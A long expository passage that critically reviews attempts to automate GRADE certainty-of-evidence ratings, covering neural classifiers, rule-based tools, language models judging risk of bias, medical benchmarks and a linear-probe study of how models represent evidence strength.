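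Their system, EvidenceGRADEr, is a neural network. It takes in numbers such as the count of participants and the limits of the confidence interval, categories such as the medical field, and text such as the abstract and the authors' conclusions. SciBERT, a small language model trained mostly on biomedical papers, turns the text into numbers. A final layer combines all the inputs and outputs either one of the four levels or a yes or no for a single domain. Šuster and colleagues tested it on reviews that weren't in its training data.

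F1 was 0.78 for risk of bias and 0.75 for imprecision, but only 0.3 to 0.4 for the other three domains. Those numbers are misleading without a baseline, because software that flags everything can still get a high F1 when most cases have the problem. If reviewers lowered the rating in a share $p$ of cases, flagging every case gives a precision of $p$ and a recall of 1, so:

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

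| Domain | Share of ratings lowered | F1 from flagging everything | F1 of the classifier | F1 without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

In the two domains where the classifier scored highest, it did barely better than flagging every body of evidence would have. For risk of bias, its precision was 0.68 and its recall 0.92. This implies that it flagged about 80 of every 100 bodies of evidence, including roughly 26 of the 41 that reviewers hadn't marked down. It beat the baseline by much more for indirectness and publication bias, although its scores there were low.

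Most of that improvement disappeared when Šuster and colleagues removed the text. They concluded that reviewers' prose contains information missing from the structured data. But reviewers write the abstract after rating the evidence, and Cochrane abstracts often state the certainty next to each result, so some of the improvement may come from text that reveals the rating. A reviewer who wants a suggested rating before writing the review would have to use the version without text, and for risk of bias that version did slightly worse than flagging everything.

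In a smaller set of cases, the researchers also gave the network the reviewers' risk-of-bias judgements on each trial. F1 for risk of bias rose only from 0.71 to 0.74. Whether to lower the rating also depends on the flawed trials' weight and results.

F1 was about 0.5 for the four-level rating, compared with about 0.24 for random guessing. It rose to 0.74 when the network only had to separate high and moderate ratings from low and very low ones. Together, the domain classifiers gave the full set of reasons correctly in only 29% of cases.

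### Fixed rules

The developers of a rule-based system write rules for when each deduction applies, and the software applies them to the data for each outcome. It doesn't learn from past ratings. *Toward automating GRADE classification* tested one such system, URSE, on 115 Cochrane reviews. The 2025 paper describes URSE as using an adaptation of GRADE. URSE's inputs include the number of participants, the risk of bias, I² and a score for how well the reviewers carried out their review, and its output is a certainty level.

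URSE gave the same level as human evaluators in 63.2% of cases, with a kappa of 0.44. Solving the formula for kappa gives the agreement that chance alone would have produced:

$$p_e = \frac{p_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa} = \frac{0.632 - 0.44}{1 - 0.44} \approx 0.34$$

So two raters who assigned levels at random, as often as URSE and the evaluators did, would be expected to agree about 34% of the time, compared with the observed 63.2%. If both had used the levels in the proportions that Šuster and colleagues found, chance agreement would have been about 28%, so the ratings in the URSE sample were probably less evenly spread across the levels. The kappa matches that of Hartling and colleagues' two reviewers on bronchiolitis, but the two samples differ too much to show that URSE is as good as a person.

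The paper reports an accuracy of 0.97 for imprecision, 0.90 for heterogeneity and 0.73 for risk of bias. The first two are high partly because the rules reduce each domain to a number, leaving out where the confidence interval lies and how much the effects differ. *Misusing I2 for inconsistency, overlooking OIS for imprecision* warns human raters against relying too heavily on I² and against treating each domain as a yes-or-no decision, and a rule with a fixed cutoff always does both.

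The score for the review's methods is a stranger choice, because it isn't a GRADE domain. Reviewers who search thoroughly and follow every standard may still find only two small, badly run trials, so a review can deserve a high score for its methods even when its evidence deserves a low rating.

Rules have a practical advantage over a trained network because a reviewer can see which rule caused a deduction and dispute it. URSE's developers recommend combining it with human evaluation and consider full automation inappropriate for now.

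### Language models as judges of bias

Both designs need someone to supply the risk of bias, or a good proxy for it. A language model can read the trial report directly. In a typical study, researchers give the model the full text of one trial and the criteria from a standard checklist, and it returns a judgement for each kind of flaw. They then compare its judgements with those of human reviewers.

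Early results conflicted. *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lai, Ge and colleagues, 2024) found that two models were correct 84.5% and 89.5% of the time, as judged by three experts. *Exploring the potential of Claude 2 for risk of bias assessment* (Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, 2025) found only slight to fair agreement between Claude 2 and Cochrane reviewers. The gap has several possible causes. The second study used a different model and different prompts, and it used RoB 2, a newer and more complicated checklist on which human raters also agree poorly.

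The choice of human reference alone can matter a great deal. *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* compared one set of model judgements with both the published Cochrane judgements and those of the study's own reviewers.

| RoB 2 domain | Match with Cochrane | Match with the study's reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | 75% | 85% |
| Departures from the assigned treatment | 57.5% | 65% |
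| Missing outcome data | 70% | 83.8% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Selective reporting | 73.8% | 93.8% |
| Overall | 57.5% | 65% |

In *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, the model's overall agreement with reviewers was well above that of some pairs of humans but clearly below the roughly 80% that the best pairs reach. On selective reporting, the same model answers were 20 points more accurate when measured against one group of people than against the other.

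Models do best where the trial report contains a sentence that answers the question. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used software to write and refine the prompts. For each kind of flaw, the software tested prompts on 30 labelled examples, and a second model suggested changes based on the mistakes. Using the final prompts, two small versions of GPT-5 matched the published judgements on 79.5% of 100 trials for the method of randomisation, which authors usually describe in a line or two. Agreement fell to 59.1% for concealing the next assignment from staff, and to 30.4% for missing outcome data.

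That last figure is below the 33% expected from guessing among "low", "high" and "unclear". The models were far too strict. They gave a "low" rating to only 19% of the trials that reviewers had rated at low risk from missing data. The 30 examples may partly explain this, because the researchers had divided them equally among the three answers, while the published judgements were much less evenly split. For selective reporting, reviewers had labelled 89% of the trials "low risk". A pair of openly available models matched only 47% of the reviewers' labels, so a program that always answered "low" would have done nearly twice as well.

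Li and colleagues also report that their prompts had higher overall accuracy than three handwritten sets. Two of those sets, including one from Lai and colleagues, allowed answers of "probably yes" and "probably no", which Li and colleagues converted to "unclear". Reviewers who use such scales normally count "probably yes" as low risk, so the conversion may have turned many of the handwritten prompts' correct answers into wrong ones.

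In *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, Di Pumpo, Riccardi and colleagues (2025) found that a customised version of ChatGPT was slightly more lenient than the humans, giving more "low risk" overall judgements. Before correcting for a model's bias, a reviewer has to check on similar trials whether it is too strict or too lenient.

The strongest result so far comes from a newer model, GPT-5 Pro. In *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study*, Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it the separate steps of five reviews their group had done, testing it between October 2025 and February 2026. With simple prompts, it was right on 83% of risk-of-bias judgements and 93% of extracted data, beating the human reviewers on both. The answer key for these two steps combined the work of GPT and humans, which may have favoured the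 model, but this was a reasonable attempt to account for the original reviewers' mistakes.

*Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (2026) looked more broadly at this kind of research and found that studies rarely included safeguards readers could verify, which gives some reason for caution.

### From trial reports to a recommendation

*From Questions to Clinical Recommendations* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes Quicker, a system that carries out every step from a clinical question to a recommendation. It uses the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, with ordinary code to pass results from one step to the next. The system breaks the question into parts, searches a database of medical papers, selects the relevant studies and extracts their data. It then judges the risk of bias, fills in a GRADE table for each outcome and drafts a recommendation.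 The user can correct the output of each step.

The researchers compared Quicker's deductions for risk of bias with those of guideline panels on 94 bodies of evidence, 74 about rheumatoid arthritis and 20 about chronic kidney disease. The panels split most of their judgements fairly evenly between "not serious" and "serious", which lowers the certainty rating by one level. Quicker rated the risk "serious" more often than the panels did and never rated it "very serious", which lowers the rating by two levels. It therefore deducted too much from some evidence and too little from the evidence with the most serious risk of bias.

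The researchers also compared Quicker's reasons with the panels' in 41 cases where the panels had explained a deduction. Quicker was good at finding problems with randomisation and blinding but poor at finding problems with missing data. It missed selective reporting entirely, perhaps because the planned and reported outcomes can be many pages apart or in separate documents. The small GPT-5 models had the opposite problem with missing data, so the results agree on which flaws are hard to judge but not on which way a model will err.

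Li, Jiang and colleagues partly defend Quicker by noting that panels don't always judge risk of bias by itself, and may not mark evidence down for it if they are already lowering the rating for imprecision. Quicker had no record of that reasoning, so some of its apparent errors may be sensible judgements about the trials that differ from the panel's recorded ones.

Quicker extracted categories, such as the type of study, almost perfectly, but its precision on numerical data was only 71.56%. Two rheumatologists were about 80% accurate when they worked with it, which was better than they managed alone. A trial with two groups contributes at least four counts to a risk ratio: the patients and the events in each group. If errors are independent, a system that gets each count right 71.56% of the time gets all four right for only 26% of trials, and one that reaches GPT-5 Pro's 93% does so for 75%.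 Errors probably cluster in badly reported trials, which would raise both figures somewhat.

One medical postgraduate working with Quicker produced each recommendation in 20 to 40 minutes in a test of the whole system, and Li, Jiang and colleagues judged the results highly consistent with existing guidelines. But they compared only the risk-of-bias deductions with human judgments, not the final certainty levels. Pietrancosta and colleagues didn't test GRADE ratings either. Good results on the steps before a rating don't show that a model can make the rating.

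### Matching the conclusions of reviews

A benchmark called MedEvidence comes closer to testing the whole judgement. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, turned the findings of 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions. Each asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies that the reviewers used, in full where the licence allows it and otherwise as abstracts, but not the review. It writes a rationale and then picks one of five answers:

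- Higher, or lower: the reviewers reported a difference, with or without a qualification such as "may".
- No difference: the reviewers found no difference, or no statistically significant one.
- Uncertain effect: the reviewers analysed the data but couldn't reach a definite conclusion.
- Insufficient data: no study had the data needed for an analysis.

DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 25 models, at 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Three clinicians averaged 71.7% on a sample of 20 questions, each spending about ten minutes per question. With only 60 answers, their true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 83%, so their lead over the best model may be due to chance. Extra medical training didn't help the models and usually lowered their scores. Models that reason at length before answering did no better overall than those that don't.

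Every model did badly on "uncertain effect". One question was whether starting HIV drugs early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people with HIV who also have a fungal infection of the brain. One study found no significant difference, and the only other study found a significantly higher risk. The model compared the two results without assessing their reliability and answered "higher". The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because there were few cases, the confidence intervals were wide, and the doctors who made the partly subjective diagnosis knew each patient's treatment.

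Another question was whether daily testing of pupils and staff exposed to covid-19 led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The reviewers were uncertain, partly because many staff test results were missing. No model answered correctly. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference", citing an interval for the rate ratio from 0.75 to 1.22. That interval is too wide to show that the policies were equivalent. It also covered only infections with symptoms, while the question was about all infections.

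Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak studies, and these examples support that. The overall scores are harder to interpret because the answer key sometimes rewards the same mistake by counting "no significant difference" as "no difference". For a question about closing a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes, the official answer, taken from a 2015 review, is "no difference". DeepSeek V3 replied "uncertain effect" because one of the three trials had found fewer strokes in some of its analyses, and the benchmark marked it wrong. The model's answer was better justified than the official one, and in 2017 further trial results showed that closing the hole does prevent strokes in selected patients.

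The key also omits hedges. "Reduces deaths" (high certainty) and "may reduce deaths" (low certainty) both become "lower", so a model can answer correctly without distinguishing between them. MedEvidence tests whether a model can find the direction of an effect and recognise extreme uncertainty, but not whether it can tell the four GRADE levels apart.

The models' accuracy rose steadily with the certainty rating that reviewers gave the evidence. Polzak and colleagues take this as a further sign that models can't judge the quality of studies. Part of the trend follows from the design, because the answers models find hardest, "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data", are correct mostly when the evidence has a low rating. The paper also doesn't break down the clinicians' accuracy by rating, and they may have had the same difficulty.

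A related result is partly circular. DeepSeek V3 scored 92% on questions where all the studies agreed with the review and 41% where none did, but the researchers also used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether a study agreed. They gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if the model's answer matched the review's. For a question with only one study, full agreement means little more than that DeepSeek V3 had already answered correctly.

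The researchers also tried a more demanding prompt, which told the model to summarise each study's design and population and grade the study before answering. It helped the weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20%. The grading table in that prompt ranks study designs, with randomised trials near the top and expert opinion at the bottom. The table doesn't account for imprecision across a body of evidence or for trials that contradict each other, so the poor result doesn't show that a prompt based on GRADE would fail.

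Memorisation of the reviews doesn't seem to explain the scores, because DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 32.4% when it wasn't given the studies. Familiarity with the reviews may matter more in other tests. Wang and Chen (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 questions from guidelines and Cochrane reviews. Accuracy was about 90% on structured guideline recommendations but 60% to 70% on review questions, and it was higher for more frequently cited reviews. Those reviews are likely to appear more often in training data, although they may also have clearer findings.

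Princeton's *SciConBench* is better suited to testing current models. It has more than 9,000 questions from Cochrane reviews, and its developers add newly published reviews every month, before models can have learned them in training. They test the latest model from each of seven leading laboratories. The models search the web for studies, while the software blocks the review itself and other pages that reveal the answer. SciConBench checks the models' answers against the individual facts in the reviewers' conclusions. It counts a certainty level only where the reviewers included one in those conclusions, so it also isn't a test of GRADE ratings.

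The models in the MedEvidence and Quicker studies date from 2025 or earlier, and companies have since released much stronger ones. GPT-5 Pro's results suggest that reading trial reports and extracting numbers are becoming less of an obstacle. The results are weaker evidence of whether newer models would answer "uncertain effect" when they should.

### How a mistake in one domain reaches the rating

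GRADE combines the domains by subtraction, so mistakes in any of them can change the result. If high counts as 4 and very low as 1, the rating is:

$$G = \max\left(1,\; S - \sum_{i=1}^{5} d_i\right)$$

Here $S$ is the starting level, and $d_i$ is the number of levels taken off for each of the five domains. A model that overlooks the lack of blinding in the asthma trials will rate the claimed benefit moderate instead of low, so "may prevent attacks" will become "likely prevents attacks". If a body of evidence should lose two levels for risk of bias and one for imprecision, a system like Quicker that never takes off two levels for bias will rate it low instead of very low.

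Small error rates add up across domains. If a system is right 90% of the time in each of the five domains, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right in 59% of cases (0.9⁵). If each error is equally likely to add or remove a level, some errors will cancel out, and the final rating will be right about 63% of the time.

URSE's results fit this pattern surprisingly well. Its accuracy was 0.97 for imprecision, 0.73 for risk of bias, 0.90 for heterogeneity and 0.98 for the quality of the review. The product of these is 0.62, and URSE's overall agreement was 63.2%. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the errors are unlikely to be fully independent and some wouldn't change the final level. URSE was least accurate on risk of bias. If it judged that perfectly and nothing else changed, the product would be 0.86.

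A correct rating can also hide errors. A system that misses a problem with blinding but wrongly finds inconsistency will still give the right level. Errors can also go unnoticed at very low, the lowest level, because a fourth deduction has no effect on evidence that has already lost three levels. Researchers can't detect either kind of error if they report only how often the final ratings match. A reviewer who reads the reasons might notice them, as might a guideline panel that wants to know what kind of trial would raise the certainty.

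Rounding causes a different sort of error. If a reviewer could measure concern in fractions of a level and found 0.6 for risk of bias and 0.6 for imprecision, a system that rounds each domain separately would take off two levels, although the total is closer to one. With 0.4 in each of three domains, it would take off nothing, although the total is again about one. For this kind of reason, *Misusing I2 for inconsistency* recommends treating both the domains and the overall certainty as continuous. A system that outputs only "serious" or "not serious" for each domain discards the information needed to do that.

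Mistakes before the rating can affect several domains at once. In Pietrancosta and colleagues' study, GPT-5 Pro's searches found 85% of the relevant papers. It kept 80% of relevant papers when screening abstracts and 46% when screening full texts. The researchers tested each step separately, starting from correct material. If the steps ran in sequence with independent errors, about 31% of the relevant papers would reach the rating stage.

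If the remaining asthma trials had 31% of the original weight and gave the same risk ratio of 0.80, the confidence interval would widen from 0.62–1.03 to about 0.51–1.26. The upper limit would rise from 3 more attacks per 1,000 to 26 more. Even a system that applied every GRADE rule correctly would then lower the certainty that the drug does no important harm from moderate to low because of imprecision. Losing trials could also change how much weight the flawed ones carry, or remove the trials whose results disagree with the rest.

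### GRADErater and the decisions left to reviewers

The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool called GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers began with decision rules rather than a language model. They derived rules for each domain from official GRADE guidance, for both ordinary and network meta-analyses, and had GRADE experts validate them. A first version is online, and the developers are evaluating its rules and interface. They plan to revise it and then ask the Working Group for formal approval. They will later add features based on generative AI and a link to GRADEpro, the software many reviewers use to prepare GRADE tables.

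The programme for Cochrane's *GRADE Workshop* includes the launch of the GRADErater prototype and a separate tool, GRADEbot, which helps people use GRADE. Starting with rules makes sense for an official tool because reviewers can check each rule against the guidance, and two people who enter the same data should get the same rating. A language model could later read the trial reports and suggest what to enter. But two people may still enter different data, because many of the inputs are judgements.

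*GRADE Meets AI* (Guyatt, 2026) lists some of the judgements that a reviewer still has to make. The list comes from the ongoing work of Guyatt's group on its own AI tool for Core GRADE. The table adds an example of how each judgement can affect the rating.

| What the reviewer specifies | How it can change the rating |
|---|---|
| The question | It determines which trials count as indirect |
| The source of the baseline risk | The asthma drug's interval reaches the harm threshold at a risk of 400 per 1,000 but not at 100 |
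| The threshold, including the smallest important difference for each outcome | An interval of 6 to 52 deaths prevented per 1,000 is precise enough for a threshold of 5 but not for 10 |
| Whether an estimate is so close to zero that the target should be "little or no effect" | For bleeding on corticosteroids, the new target can avoid a deduction for imprecision |
| How much weight flawed trials need before they dominate | Trials with 60% of the weight dominate at a cutoff of 55% but not at 65% |
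| Subgroup analyses, with the expected direction of each effect | A credible explanation for conflicting results lets the reviewer rate each group separately |
| A fixed-effect or random-effects model | It changes the width of the confidence interval |

The choice between a random-effects and a fixed-effect model can greatly change the interval around a pooled estimate. A Cochrane review of cholera vaccines pooled two trials of the vaccine Shanchol, which found risk ratios of 0.24 and 0.55 after two years. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials, gives a pooled ratio of 0.36 with an interval from 0.16 to 0.81. A fixed-effect model, which assumes that both trials estimate the same effect, gives 0.32 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.38.

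Suppose health officials would use the vaccine only if it prevented at least half of cases. The fixed-effect interval lies below 0.5, so the software would find no imprecision. The random-effects interval crosses 0.5, so the software would lower the rating by one level. A reviewer who chose the fixed-effect model might still lower the rating for inconsistency, because the two trials fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A reviewer who chose the random-effects model would have to decide whether lowering it for both imprecision and inconsistency would count the same disagreement twice.

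Guyatt wants AI tools to justify all their key decisions so that someone who understands GRADE deeply can check them. That safeguard works only if people are willing to disagree with the software. Kamso and colleagues' raters seldom changed their software's suggested ratings. Researchers could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by planting wrong deductions among the suggestions and counting how many the reviewers leave uncorrected.

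## Grading a claim from its text alone

Someone who asks a chatbot whether propolis helps with mouth ulcers doesn't usually attach the trials. Unless the model searches for them, it can use only what it learned in training and any cues in the question's wording. The claim "antibiotics help children with middle ear infections" contains no such cues, so without knowledge of the trials, a model could grade it correctly only by luck.

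Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested 22 openly available models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, on clinical claims without showing them the studies behind those claims, in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*. Six had extra medical training and four had training in step-by-step reasoning, but all 22 are much weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The study concludes that models have an internal signal of evidence strength but fail to express it when asked, though I think the data support only a weaker conclusion.

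### Reading a grade from a model's activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for each piece of text, called activations. To find out whether activations contain information about some property, researchers train a simple classifier to predict the property from them. They call this classifier a linear probe. Tayebi Arasteh used probes like this:

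1. Run a claim through the model and record the activations at the claim's last piece of text, in every layer. The model itself doesn't change.
2. Fit a probe for the four grades on 14,425 labelled claims.
3. Choose the best layer on a second set of 3,093 claims, and measure the probe's accuracy on a third set of 3,093.
4. Separately, ask the model to rate the strength of the evidence behind each test claim as high, moderate, low or very low.

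The probe gives each grade $k$ a probability:

$$p_k(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, and $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the list of weights the probe learns for grade $k$. The constant $b_k$ can raise the probability of grades that are common in the training data. To rank claims, the study numbers the grades from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) and averages these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. A claim with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, from very low to high, would score 2.2.

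The probes' median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718, and they gave the right grade for a median of 47.0% of claims. The models' stated grades were right 22.2% of the time, or 21.8% when the prompt included eight labelled examples. Guessing at random among the four grades would be right 25% of the time.

The order of the stated grades also had little relation to the order of the labels. A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated. Among the models that gave usable answers, the median rank correlation with the labels was 0.342 for the probes, −0.034 for the grades stated without examples and 0.075 for the grades stated with examples.

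### The most common grade

The test set contained 77 high, 761 moderate, 1,501 low and 754 very low claims. The paper doesn't compare the probes with a program that always answers "low", but by its counts that program would be right on 1,501 of 3,093 claims, or 48.5%. The probes' median accuracy was 47.0%, and 18 of the 22 scored below the program. The program is also 26 points more accurate than the models' stated grades, so it can match the probes' entire 25-point advantage over those grades without reading a claim.

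The probes had an advantage because about half of their training claims were labeled "low", so they could learn that "low" was usually the best guess. The models had no such information when they answered without examples. When they were given eight examples, two for each grade, the examples may have suggested that all four grades were equally common.

Without examples, the models were about 40 points less accurate than the probes on claims graded low or very low, but 14 points more accurate on those graded moderate. This suggests that many of the models answered "moderate" by default. A model that always answered "moderate" would be right 24.6% of the time.

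The comparison using prompts without examples excludes six models because they gave too few usable grades or gave the same grade in more than 80% of their answers. Tayebi Arasteh argues that excluding them makes the measured gap conservative, if anything. But that depends on which grade they favoured. The rule would have excluded a model that always answered "low", even though that model would have beaten most of the probes.

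The rank correlations are better evidence of a difference between the probes and the stated grades, because always favouring one grade can't produce a correlation. The probes found some of the order in the labels, but the models' answers didn't reflect it. How much this matters depends on what the labels measured.

### Where the labels came from

The study combined claims from four sources:

| Source | Claims | Basis of the label |
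|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, a database of randomised trials | 19,870 | The trial's rank by estimated risk of bias |
| Medical reversals, established practices that later trials overturned | 395 | "High", the assumed strength before the reversal |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel on community health programmes | 224 | The strength of the panel's finding |
| US Preventive Services Task Force | 122 | The letter grade |

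About 96% of the labels come from Trialstreamer, whose software estimates the probability that each trial has a low risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh labelled the top quarter of trials "moderate", the middle half "low" and the bottom quarter "very low". A fixed cutoff would have given almost all the trials the same label, because most have similar probabilities.

These labels differ greatly from GRADE ratings because they describe single trials rather than bodies of evidence and cover only one of the five domains. A quarter of the trials get "very low" however good the trials are as a group. One illustrative claim with that label is that polished surfaces were "insignificantly" rougher than glazed ones. Neither a model nor a dentist could work out from that sentence where the trial ranks. Memory probably wouldn't help much either, since the median trial in the database had only 66 participants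 and few people will have written about a trial that small.

A further problem is that the software estimates risk of bias from counts of words and short phrases in a trial's title and abstract, as Marshall, Nye and colleagues (2020) explain in *Trialstreamer*. The claims in the test are sentences about key findings that the same system extracted from those abstracts. So for most claims, the probes were predicting the output of a word-count model from part of the text it had counted.

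Marshall and colleagues tested the software against reviewers' judgements. Its AUROC for identifying trials at low risk of bias was 0.80, but its F1 was only 0.45 when it sorted trials into two groups. They therefore use the score to rank search results, not as a definitive rating.

All the high claims come from the three smaller sources, and they look different from the rest. The median reversal is 130 words long, compared with 22 for a Trialstreamer claim. A classifier could therefore do fairly well just by recognising a claim's source. The figures for the two simple rules in the table below are calculated from the study's counts and don't appear in the paper.

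| Method | AUROC | Right grades |
|---|---|---|
| Word-count classifier | 0.789 | – |
| Probe on activations (median of 22 models) | 0.718 | 47.0% |
| Rule: "low" if from Trialstreamer, otherwise "high" | 0.64 | 50.7% |
| Rule: always "low" | 0.50 | 48.5% |
| Model's stated grade (median of 16 models) | – | 22.2% |

A classifier that only recognises whether a claim comes from Trialstreamer would achieve more than half of the probes' AUROC gain over chance. When Tayebi Arasteh tested the probes within a single source, where recognising the source can't help, the median AUROC fell to 0.599, which is above chance but a weak signal.

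Some of the "high" labels also conflict with the text of the claim. One claim concerns locked boxes for storing pesticides, which the World Health Organization advocated in farming areas. According to the text, the boxes did not reduce self-poisoning in a trial of more than 53,000 households in Sri Lanka, and this result was a reversal. The "high" label applies to the belief, before the trial, that the boxes work. A model that read the whole text could sensibly answer "very low" for that belief, but the study would count that answer as wrong.

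The study also converts the Task Force's D grade to "very low", although a D can rest on strong evidence against a service. This affects only 19 claims, too few to change the main results.

### What the wording explains

The word-count classifier gives more weight to words that are unusual in the collection. It had a higher AUROC than every probe. Adding a model's activations to the word counts never helped, and lowered the AUROC by 0.056 on average.

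Extra information shouldn't hurt a well-fitted classifier, so the probes may have overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training claims. Overfitting would also explain why most of them did worse than always answering "low", and it might explain the surprising result that the smallest model had the best probe. Within the Qwen3 family, AUROC fell from 0.757 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.704 for the 14-billion-parameter one. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that larger models spread information out in ways that are hard to read with a linear probe. But the 14-billion-parameter model also produces 5,120 activations per layer, compared with 1,024 for the smallest, so its probe had five times as many weights to fit on the same claims.

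Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to judge results like these. Researchers first measure how well simple features of the input predict the property (the floor) and estimate the best score that the full input allows (the ceiling). They then calculate how much of the distance between the two the probe covers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

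The evidence-grade probes have an AUROC of 0.718, lower than the word-count classifier's 0.789. On a scale where the classifier scores 0 and a perfect AUROC scores 1, the probes score (0.718 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789), or about −0.34. This result therefore gives no evidence that the activations contain information beyond the words.

Garg's checks of earlier studies show that probes sometimes pass this test. Other researchers had trained probes on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97% of the time, while a word-based classifier was right 49% of the time. But a classifier using only the words of the conversation did about as well as probes that detect a user's age, gender or education.

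*Structured but Silent* (2026) found another case where probes beat word counts, this time in identifying which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording, a probe of Llama 3.1 8B was right 60% of the time and a word-count classifier 39%. This suggests that the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, which Tayebi Arasteh also used, can contain more than a list of words.

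The poor result for evidence grades may therefore have more to do with the labels than with the models. The labels came mostly from word counts, so a word-count classifier was bound to predict them well. Its success doesn't show that the models lack a deeper representation of evidence strength, because this test could hardly have detected one.

A better test would use GRADE ratings from systematic reviews. Tayebi Arasteh looked for pairs of nearly identical claims with different grades, which would separate evidence strength from wording, but found almost none. Systematic reviews contain many such pairs. For example, reviewers gave a high rating to the claim that antibiotics affect pain and a moderate rating to the claim that they affect vomiting, though the claims differ by only one word.

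### Transfer, truth and steering

A probe that detects a general representation of evidence strength should work on a grading system it wasn't trained on. Tayebi Arasteh trained probes on two of the three grading systems (the reversals don't come from one) and tested them on the third. The median AUROC was 0.520, slightly below the 0.531 obtained with shuffled labels.

Part of this failure comes from inconsistent labels. The study labels a claim "low" when the community panel finds insufficient evidence, but "very low" when the Preventive Services Task Force does. Even a probe that measured evidence strength perfectly would therefore get some claims wrong. Poor transfer is also common among probes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for truthfulness usually fail on new tasks, though transfer was better between some pairs of tasks than others.

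The study also reports that the activations represent evidence strength and truth separately. Tayebi Arasteh built a set of claims in which grade and truth were unrelated, and found that the direction for grade was at right angles to the direction for truth. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. Almost all the low-grade claims in this set also came from one source and the high-grade claims from others, so the probe could identify the grade 99.9% of the time by recognising the source. The result may show only that source and truth are separate.

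In a final experiment, the study tried to change the models' answers by steering. Researchers steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\bar{h}\,\hat{\mathbf{w}}$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{w}}$ is the direction for higher grades, $\bar{h}$ is the typical size of the activations in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the size and sign of the shift. If the direction controlled how certain the model sounds, a positive $\alpha$ should make it sound more certain and a negative $\alpha$ less certain. Across six models, the grade direction had no more effect than random directions (p = 0.39), and its effect was larger in only three. Six models are too few to rule out a modest effect. If the direction mostly reflects vocabulary and source, there is little reason to expect it to control stated certainty.

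Tayebi Arasteh suggests using the probes as an outside check that flags weakly supported claims for a clinician to review. The median AUROC for separating low and very low claims from the rest was 0.692, so a flagged claim would be somewhat more likely than others to be labelled low or very low. The median accuracy was 70.6%, which is below the 72.9% that flagging every claim would achieve, because 2,255 of the 3,093 test claims had one of those labels. The flags would also reflect a claim's place in a risk-of-bias ranking rather than the certainty of the evidence.

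Even with these caveats, the grades that these models stated contained almost no information about the labels, while the wording of the claims contained some. This gives users of small open models a reason not to rely on a grade produced from a bare claim. The study doesn't establish that the models had a good estimate of evidence strength and failed to state it. Tayebi Arasteh acknowledges that better prompts or light training might improve the stated grades.

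Models can represent properties of evidence they are given. Garg trained small models to estimate the overall effect in simulated meta-analyses from each study's result and the variance due to chance. The models weren't given the amount by which true effects varied between studies, which is what GRADE's inconsistency domain is about. A probe could still estimate it from their activations with an R² of 0.64, where 1 would be perfect and 0.76 was the highest possible from the data. A model grading a bare claim isn't given the study results, so it has to recall them from training.

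### Recalling the evidence from memory

Larger models have probably memorised much more of the medical literature. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, asked models 8,530 questions based on Cochrane reviews and had them rate the quality of the evidence on a five-level scale. Given only the question, GPT-5 matched the labelled rating in 38.8% of cases and GPT-4o-mini in 32.1%.

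Always giving the most common label is a fairer baseline than guessing at random among five levels, which would be right 20% of the time. Of the Cochrane ratings that Šuster and colleagues collected, 34% were "low". If Wang and Chen's labels have a similar spread, GPT-5 did only slightly better than always answering "low". The labels also contain errors. GPT-4o extracted them from the abstracts, and human reviewers noticed that it sometimes overlooked explicit statements that the evidence was of low or very low quality.

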